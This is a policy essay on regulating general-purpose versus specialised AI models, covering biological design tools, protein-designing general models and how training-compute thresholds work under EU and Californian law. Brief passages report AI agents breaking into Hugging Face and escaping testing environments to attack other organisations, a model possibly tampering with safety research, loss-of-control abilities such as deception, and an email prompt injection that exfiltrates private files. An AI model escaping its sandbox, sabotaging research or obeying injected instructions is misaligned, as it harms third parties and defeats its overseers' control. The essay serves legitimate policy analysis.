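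The discovery shows that frontier models can have very dangerous abilities, but not that generality produced those abilities. The companies have not said how they trained the models, and a model that could only do mathematics might have found the same weaknesses.

It does show that experts can badly misjudge when a dangerous ability will arrive, since only ten months passed between Bengio and colleagues' report and the announcement. The kind of danger was less surprising, because Anderljung and colleagues had listed powerful hacking abilities as a concern in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing their models for cryptographic skill. The unexpected capabilities problem has therefore been more about the timing of abilities than their nature.

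The harm from such discoveries also depends on who makes them first. In July, before the December announcement, Green considered AI's new skill well timed because cryptographers are replacing the internet's older algorithms, and AI could expose weak replacements before the world depends on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI add that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws.

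The premise about removal holds better for some abilities than for others. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmful and harmless tasks in fields such as virology share much of the same vocabulary and reasoning, so further training meant to erase the harmful ability changes weights that the harmless one also needs. Developers can instead filter the training data, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Filtering should work best when the dangerous knowledge is in identifiable documents. It is much less clear what a developer could remove to stop a model from finding security flaws, because programmers need the same skill to fix them.

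### Uses that nobody can list

Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended purpose. The maker of a heart monitor states what the device is for, and the regulator checks whether it does that safely. The AI Act originally took a similar approach, so general-purpose models did not fit it.

Anderljung and colleagues make a related objection to regulating AI one sector at a time. Rules for hospitals and power companies apply only to those organizations. The people most likely to misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, such as terrorists, do not work in a regulated sector, and nobody can identify them all beforehand.

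Users also change what a model can do after its release. They found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Customers train models further on their own data and connect them to search engines and other software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a developer must release a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities.

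But a regulator concerned with catastrophes needs only a list of catastrophes, which is much shorter than a list of every use. California's statute names three kinds of dangerous conduct. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on similar dangers in their safety frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action. The cryptography case supports this approach, because Anthropic and OpenAI discovered what their models could do before releasing them, and they say they test for cryptographic skill for that purpose.

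Raman and colleagues warn that a short list can draw attention away from smaller specialised tools and from slower harms such as large-scale discrimination. Testers working from the list may also miss an unfamiliar route to a catastrophe that is on it. They can check whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but they can't try every combination of instructions, software and further training that might let it help someone make one.

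Generality does matter here, because an inspector could examine a model with one dangerous ability far more thoroughly than a model with thousands of abilities that users can combine. The difficulty of listing a general model's uses is a reason to keep monitoring it after release, but it doesn't show that testing beforehand is useless.

### One model behind thousands of products

A few models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Raman and colleagues point out that a product with a narrow purpose is often built around one large model, so a legal assistant and a medical assistant that both look specialised may share the same weights.

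A flaw in a general-purpose model may also appear in many of the products built on it. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send the user's private files to the attacker, a kind of attack that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. This trick might work on every email assistant built on the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that even separately developed models can share weaknesses, so switching to another developer's product may not help.

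Generality is probably not the main cause of catastrophic risk, however, because any component can become a single point of failure if enough products rely on it. An encryption algorithm does one narrow job, yet a weakness in its mathematics affects every system that uses it. Generality contributes by making it profitable to use one model in many sectors.

Centralisation also has an advantage, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a flaw once for every customer. Bengio and colleagues caution, however, that changes after release can disrupt products that depend on the model. Developers lose this advantage when they make a model's weights public, because nobody can recall the copies.

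The evidence that shared flaws could cause a catastrophe is thin. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of deployed AI agents failing together because they run on the same model. The argument also fits EU law better than California's. If a shared flaw led thousands of AI medical assistants to recommend the wrong dose, the EU could treat this as a systemic risk, but it probably would not meet California's narrower definition of a catastrophic risk.

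### Long plans need many skills

A long plan can fail at its weakest step. An attack on a company might have five stages: choosing a target, persuading an employee to open a file, writing the malicious program, moving through the network and hiding the evidence. A specialised model might succeed 95% of the time at four of the stages but only 5% of the time at persuasion. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing the attack is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 4%. A general model that succeeds 80% of the time at every stage is worse at four of the five, but its chance of completing the attack is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

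If a human partner handles the persuasion for the specialised model and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of overall success rises to about 73%, more than double the general model's. Breadth therefore matters most when no skilled person is available to supply the skills the model lacks. It helps a government's hacking team less than it helps a novice or a model acting against everyone's wishes.

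Breadth is central to the argument about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could help a system do this, including planning, deception, persuasion, self-replication and recognising when it is being tested. A system would have to use several of them together over a long period. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not, because agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

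In September, a United Nations panel of 40 experts gave a more worried assessment. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel identified three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. It found that all three were present outside the laboratory that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chaired the February report, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

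The break-in is good evidence that agents can pursue goals their developer does not want, but weaker evidence that broad capabilities raise the risk. Breaking into a computer platform mainly takes skill in one field, and the panel's default interpretation is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview also involved long sequences of hacking, which a model specialised in computer security might manage too.

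Developers can also build a system with broad abilities by combining specialised tools. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents can already operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment. Such a system still needs a component that understands the user's request, chooses a tool and interprets the results, and this is usually a general language model. A general model can thus make a specialised one more dangerous by enabling people to use it who otherwise could not. There is little research on how much difference this makes.

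### Taking over AI research

AI researchers read papers, propose ideas, write programs, run experiments and decide what to try next. A system that could do all of this might build a more capable successor, which could then build another. A model that only designs proteins could not start this process. Supporters of frontier regulation therefore have a reason to worry about general models even if specialised ones are equally useful for making weapons.

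General models already do some of the work inside AI companies. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it used the model heavily for coding and generating data within the company. The report considered the risk that a model with such access might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals that would lead it to do so. Such risks can arise before a model's public release, so a law that applies only on release would come too late to address them.

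The claim that only a broad system could automate AI research is harder to defend. Much of the work is programming, mathematics and running experiments on computers, and a system could excel at these while being very bad at medicine, law or persuasion. Supporters can answer that choosing a promising line of research takes wider judgement, and that today's strongest programming models are also general. The common factor in benchmark scores is consistent with the second point, but it does not show that a system good at AI research has to be good at everything else.

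A model trained only on computer code could be closer to automating AI research than a chatbot that can discuss any subject. Such a model is hard to classify under both European and Californian law.

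## The case for regulating uses and specialised tools instead

Most critics of laws aimed at general models accept that AI needs some rules. Some would regulate what people do with AI, as governments do with electricity and computers. Others would judge each model, including small ones that work in one field of science, by the harm it could do. Eric Drexler and Anthony Aguirre argue that the world could do without very general systems, and Aguirre wants the law to discourage them.

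### Rules for uses

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so they think regulators are right to concentrate on use. They put AI in the same class as electricity, computers and the internet. Power companies do not try to generate electricity that criminals cannot use. Technologies of this kind also took decades to change the economy. Electrification barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

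One example is a narrow medical tool, a model for detecting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the model look good on old records but didn't help with patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed. The flaw became clear only where people used the model.

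Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse bears more directly on catastrophes. Suppose a criminal uses AI to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords, first asking for a summary of some social media profiles, then for a friendly email that mentions a colleague's holiday. Neither request is malicious in itself. Only the criminal's own software contains the plan, so a model strict enough to refuse the email would also refuse to write it for a marketing department. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise put the main defences at the point where an attacker has to obtain materials.

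In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which describes earlier attempts to restrict general technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill to make it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have gained a great deal from them.

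The comparison with electricity is weakest for deliberate attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and they do not expect the transition to be smooth. Derek Thompson, the journalist their essay responds to, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. The evidence for this is mixed, as the dispute over Mythos Preview's hacking skill shows.

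Another objection is that dangerous users will ignore rules about use, as they already ignore laws against hacking hospitals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, complains that use-based rules let companies develop systems unsafely and then tell people what not to do with them, with no way to enforce it. This is a strong objection to relying on prohibitions, but Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on better defences. They want experts to test the defences of places such as schools, hospitals and power grids, and admit that governments have been slow to pay for this work. They also accept that voluntary evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

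Some harms also happen before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during one of the company's own evaluations, so a rule for hospitals or banks would not have applied. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that better security at Hugging Face would have stopped the attack whatever its source. State officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's model-based law, either, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which was vetoed, now says settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

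Others draw different lessons from history. Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, Public TV reported in June 2026. He wants compulsory outside testing above a compute threshold, and wants the government to be able to block a release. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, agrees that AI is a normal technology but points out that American governments regulated railway prices when railways carried 90% of the country's coal. Ali would apply similar rules to the big cloud computing companies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that it does not follow from AI's gradual effects that AI resembles earlier inventions.

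Historical precedent therefore can't settle whether to regulate models or uses. Electricity itself has rules for both power stations and toasters. Narayanan and Kapoor support some rules for developers, including transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, which together make up most of SB 53. They also doubt that lawmakers can sort uses neatly by sector, because an insurer may use AI both to reject claims and to read scanned forms. They disagree with supporters of frontier regulation mainly over licences and limits on release.

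### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, it would have applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions" regardless of whether anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Second, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

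The objection about specialised models is a reason to extend the law to them rather than to exempt large ones. Newsom did not say that large models were safe, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His argument against the bill holds only if an incomplete law would be worse than none, perhaps because legislators would consider the problem solved.

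SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same gap, though legislators had noticed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that would have required the state's attorney general to propose a remedy if developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would still have required new legislation.

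Newsom has since moved closer to the bill he rejected. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations, he asked two state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on outside evaluators, independent checks on safety frameworks and a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

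### Biological design models

Biology is the best test of Newsom's claim. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines which other molecules it sticks to. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Design models work in the opposite direction. RFdiffusion, a widely used one, starts from random positions in space and adjusts them in many small steps until they form a plausible protein backbone. The user can require the backbone to fit against a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a cancer cell. A second model then proposes amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks the result.

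Evo 2 is a DNA model trained much like a language model, except that it predicts the next letter of a genome instead of the next word. It can write new genetic sequences and estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful.

Researchers use biological design models to look for drugs and vaccines. The think tank RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that the same models could help someone engineer a pathogen that evades immunity or causes a pandemic. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes these models as a different "threat surface" from language models. A novice might learn from a chatbot what experts already know, while an expert might use a design model to make something new.

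Legal tests of generality miss specialised biological models such as Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula, 6 FLOP per parameter per letter, puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than 20 times the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models, but Evo 2 falls outside the Commission's criterion because it outputs DNA. California's law would also exclude it, both because its training data is narrow and because its training compute is about 2% of the state's threshold.

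The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with this problem. It applied to most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The lower threshold makes sense if a model that learns only biology can become dangerous with far less computation than one that must also learn many other subjects. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, and would have exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of about twenty.

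Even that threshold, which would have covered the biggest models of DNA and proteins, would have missed some design tools. RFdiffusion, one of the best-known tools for designing custom proteins, learned from the three-dimensional structures of proteins, not mainly from sequences, and its training took much less than 10^23 operations.

Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. They also cite a survey of 375 tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Evo 2 is one of the exceptions, because its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general models may help users restore abilities that developers have filtered out.

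To produce a weapon, someone using a tool with a high misuse rating would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen the sequences their customers request. Kapoor and Narayanan favour this kind of downstream defence, though design models can weaken it. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Even after its makers updated the software, it missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

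Newsom was therefore right that small specialised models deserve attention, although the evidence does not show that they are more dangerous than frontier models. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues found in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (2025) that researchers had done significant work on evaluating both kinds of model for biological threats but much less on practical steps to reduce those threats. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report of August 2026 set out nine strategies for reducing the risk, which it called potentially catastrophic but manageable.

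### General models that design proteins

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general models could do some of this specialised work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. To design a protein that would bind to IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells, the model first proposed two ways the proteins might interact, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow this.

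In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs in a laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) noted that the original RFdiffusion paper had reported 19%. The comparison is rough, because success depends heavily on the target. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

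In the second experiment, the models generated new amino acid sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the loops that attach to a target, 70% bound to it. This is easier than designing a binding protein from scratch, because the overall structure is already known to work.

On computer benchmarks, some general models have overtaken specialised ones. In one benchmark, models design a new protein around a fixed fragment. An unreleased OpenAI research model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. OpenAI cautions that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

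General models have not made specialised ones redundant. In the first laboratory experiment, specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected which candidates to test. OpenAI's models are also still weak at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence.

Even so, the results make it harder to separate the dangers of general models from those of specialised ones. GPT-6 is a general model and RFdiffusion a specialised one, but both can now design proteins. This partly answers Newsom's objection, because laws on general models can now cover some of the abilities that worried him, at least in models above the compute thresholds.

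However, the specialised tools remain free to download, and general models make them easier to use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein-design procedures. If a government restricted only the specialised tools, people might be able to rebuild them with general models. Experts could still download the tools if it restricted only general models.

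Developers are also producing models that are hard to place in either category. OpenAI tuned GPT-Rosalind, a GPT model, for the life sciences, where it reviews literature, plans experiments and uses scientific databases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Although it is based on a general model, a developer might argue that its specialised purpose means it does not meet the criterion in California's law that a model be "designed for generality of output".

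### Which models are easier to guard

General models may be easier to protect against misuse than specialised tools. A few companies run the strongest general models on their own servers, so they can refuse requests, suspend accounts and add new filters quickly. OpenAI, for example, uses separate classifiers to block questions that look biologically hazardous, and SecureBio needed them switched off to test what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. A biologist who downloads RFdiffusion faces none of these controls, because the program runs on the biologist's own computer and will fit a protein to whatever target the user enters.

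If this is right, legislators could worry less about general models and more about unguarded scientific tools. But the advantage depends on who runs the model rather than on how general it is. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, a biology model, only through a website that limited what users could do with it. A general model loses these protections once its developer publishes the weights. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote in an annotated copy of Biden's order (CNAS, 2023) that training away a foundation model's safeguards may cost only a few hundred dollars.

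Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A company's filters may therefore delay misuse of a new ability only briefly. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* argues that governments have largely neglected the biological risks of open models, and that the US and China have an interest in working together on them.

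Monitoring is imperfect even when a model stays on the company's servers, because a drug company and someone planning harm might make the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that closed models may be easier to monitor, but they prefer to make powerful models widely available so that defenders can use them. A company's ability to guard its model is also a reason to require it to, since refusing customers costs money and a competitor may be less strict.

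### Treating generality as a choice

The arguments so far assume that companies will keep building general models. Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services on request. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need broad abilities and long-term goals of its own.

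Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a policy based on a similar idea in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has much autonomy but little generality, and AlphaFold is extremely good at a narrow task. Aguirre would encourage such tools and put the heaviest legal burdens on systems that combine all three. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and the law would cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

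On this view, developers choose to make models general, and governments can discourage them from doing so. Aguirre shares Newsom's interest in specialised models but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because he wants companies to build more of them instead of general ones.

Companies have not followed Drexler's path so far. Broad training lets a company sell one model for thousands of purposes, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that large language models have made it relatively trivial to build a translation application, a narrow product with a general model inside it. The GPT-6 results strengthen the incentive, because a company has less reason to train a separate protein model if a general one performs about as well. These choices show that generality is profitable, not that it is unavoidable, and a law could change what is profitable.

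A deeper problem is that a group of specialised services can be general as a whole. A program that passes each request to the right service might be as good at planning an attack as a single broad model. Aguirre's policy would therefore need a test of generality for entire systems, and neither the EU nor California has a precise one even for single models. The policy would also do little about narrow models that are dangerous by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that limiting who can build powerful AI leaves many products dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Aguirre accepts heavy restrictions because he expects humans to lose control of systems that combine all three properties.

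Generality and danger can occur separately, as the examples below show. A model's place in the table can also depend on when and how people assess it. An early RAND study found that language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded that newer models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

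| | Could help cause a catastrophe | Little or no known catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability | The language models in RAND's early study of biological attacks |
| **Specialised** | The drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons | AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess better than any human |

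## How a training-compute threshold works

When a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds a legal threshold, duties apply even if no official has examined the model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP.

### Estimating the total

Researchers usually write the estimate of six operations per parameter per token as C = 6ND, for N parameters and D training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

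C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The training compute for Meta's model was nearly four times the EU's threshold but 38% of California's. The model would have reached California's threshold if Meta had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network, so N should include only the parameters used for each token. If a model of Llama's size used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

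Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16,000 H100s would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 69 days.

The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The margin matters only near the threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, may have used 1.1 × 10^25.

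### What counts towards the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which one of its recitals says includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that a model produces). The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including any that directly changes its weights, so reinforcement learning counts. The model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning probably count too, because the Commission includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

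When counting training compute, developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research done only to inform their engineers. They can also leave out the training of separate models that score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the small model's total. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, 10^24 to generate answers from it and 2 × 10^24 to train a small model on those answers. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, although some of its ability comes from a training run far above that threshold.

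California's statute counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't escape the law by switching to another number format. It doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

Whether to count post-training compute was once in dispute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that the research linking compute to ability was about pretraining, and that companies fine-tune the same model so often that they would have to keep remeasuring its compute. Fine-tuning also typically added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Yet they cited estimates that post-training could improve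 a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, counting the extra 1% would not make the total a much better guide to what the model can do.

Their argument became weaker once developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Heim later helped write a study for the Commission's research service that took a broader view. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly changes a deployed model's weights unless a specific exclusion applies, and say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

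### From the total to legal duties

| Law | Threshold | Legal status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
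| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Similar duties for large developers, plus outside evaluation |

Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue.

The American threshold is ten times the European one, but training compute grows fast enough to cover that gap in about 20 months, given Heim and Koessler's estimate that it increases about fourfold a year. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold and about half of California's.

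The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining begins, since they have to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance. A developer that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. One that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model, because later reinforcement learning could push the total over.

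The developer can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the category. It has to show that the model's abilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission won't accept the argument that good safeguards make the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

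The standard of comparison rises as the best models improve. A model just above 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023, but a developer training such a model today has a much better chance of rebutting the presumption. The rebuttal procedure therefore corrects some of the threshold's errors, though each correction takes time for both the developer and the Commission.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

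Unlike the EU, California has no procedure for adding or exempting individual models. SB 53 covers every foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations and no others, regardless of how dangerous a model is. Developers can predict more easily than in the EU whether the law covers their models, but the state can't correct a mistake about a particular model without new legislation.

### When another company modifies a model

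Under EU rules, a developer's work on its own model from the main pretraining run onward counts as part of the same model. If another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the limit proportional because a larger model takes more compute to process the same extra data.

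A company that exceeds the compute limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. For other general-purpose models, the Commission requires the company to document only its own changes and the new training data. Most companies will never reach the limit, since fine-tuning has usually taken about 1% of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the limit and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

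The test is badly suited to one of the most worrying modifications, training away an open model's safeguards. This may cost only a few hundred dollars, as Paul Scharre pointed out, so someone could make a model much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of its original compute. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider if it could find them, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

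SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, though the wording leaves some doubt because the statute counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications toward the model's total.

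### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler's case for using compute starts from its link to a model's capabilities. As developers train language models with more compute, the models' errors in predicting new text fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on other tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Each step is less certain than the one before, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

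Compute has a practical advantage over more direct measures because developers can estimate it before training starts. They know roughly how many chips they will use and for how long, but they cannot test a model before training it or count its users before releasing it. Regulators can therefore prepare before the model is finished.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month, and 10^26 would occupy 100,000 for the same time. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using without seeing the model or its data. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare the formula's estimate with the hardware estimate, monitor large computing clusters and protect whistleblowers who know of undeclared runs. A developer can stay below the threshold by using less compute, but this usually produces a weaker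 model. Heim and Koessler recognise that better algorithms gradually change this trade-off.

Finally, a high threshold spares small developers. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the final training run alone costs about $14 million at 10^25 FLOP and $140 million at 10^26. A university laboratory or start-up with a few million dollars can tell without legal advice that it is below both thresholds.

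Critics think legislators gave up too much for this convenience. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that the thresholds rely on only one dimension and depart from the AI Act's original, technology-neutral approach. The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooked the purpose of a threshold, and that compute can be a good way to decide which models to examine even if it is a poor measure of danger.

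### A filter, not a measure of risk

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine what safeguards the developer needs. A law could also require some precautions from the start, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The threshold can be fairly low because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it has to do some paperwork and testing but doesn't face a ban. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a more serious error, since nobody may examine it.

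They judge that the AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order mostly used compute in this way. The same is true of SB 53. It requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, but does not prescribe safeguards for every model above 10^26 operations.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how compute could be used alongside better measures. A capability threshold is an ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. For example, American aviation rules allow no more than one failure per billion flight hours that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely.

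In principle, a risk threshold is the best basis for a decision, because the probability and severity of harm are what matter. But nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the tests and long experience that let engineers estimate the failure rate of an aircraft part. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, and basing most development and release decisions on the capability thresholds.

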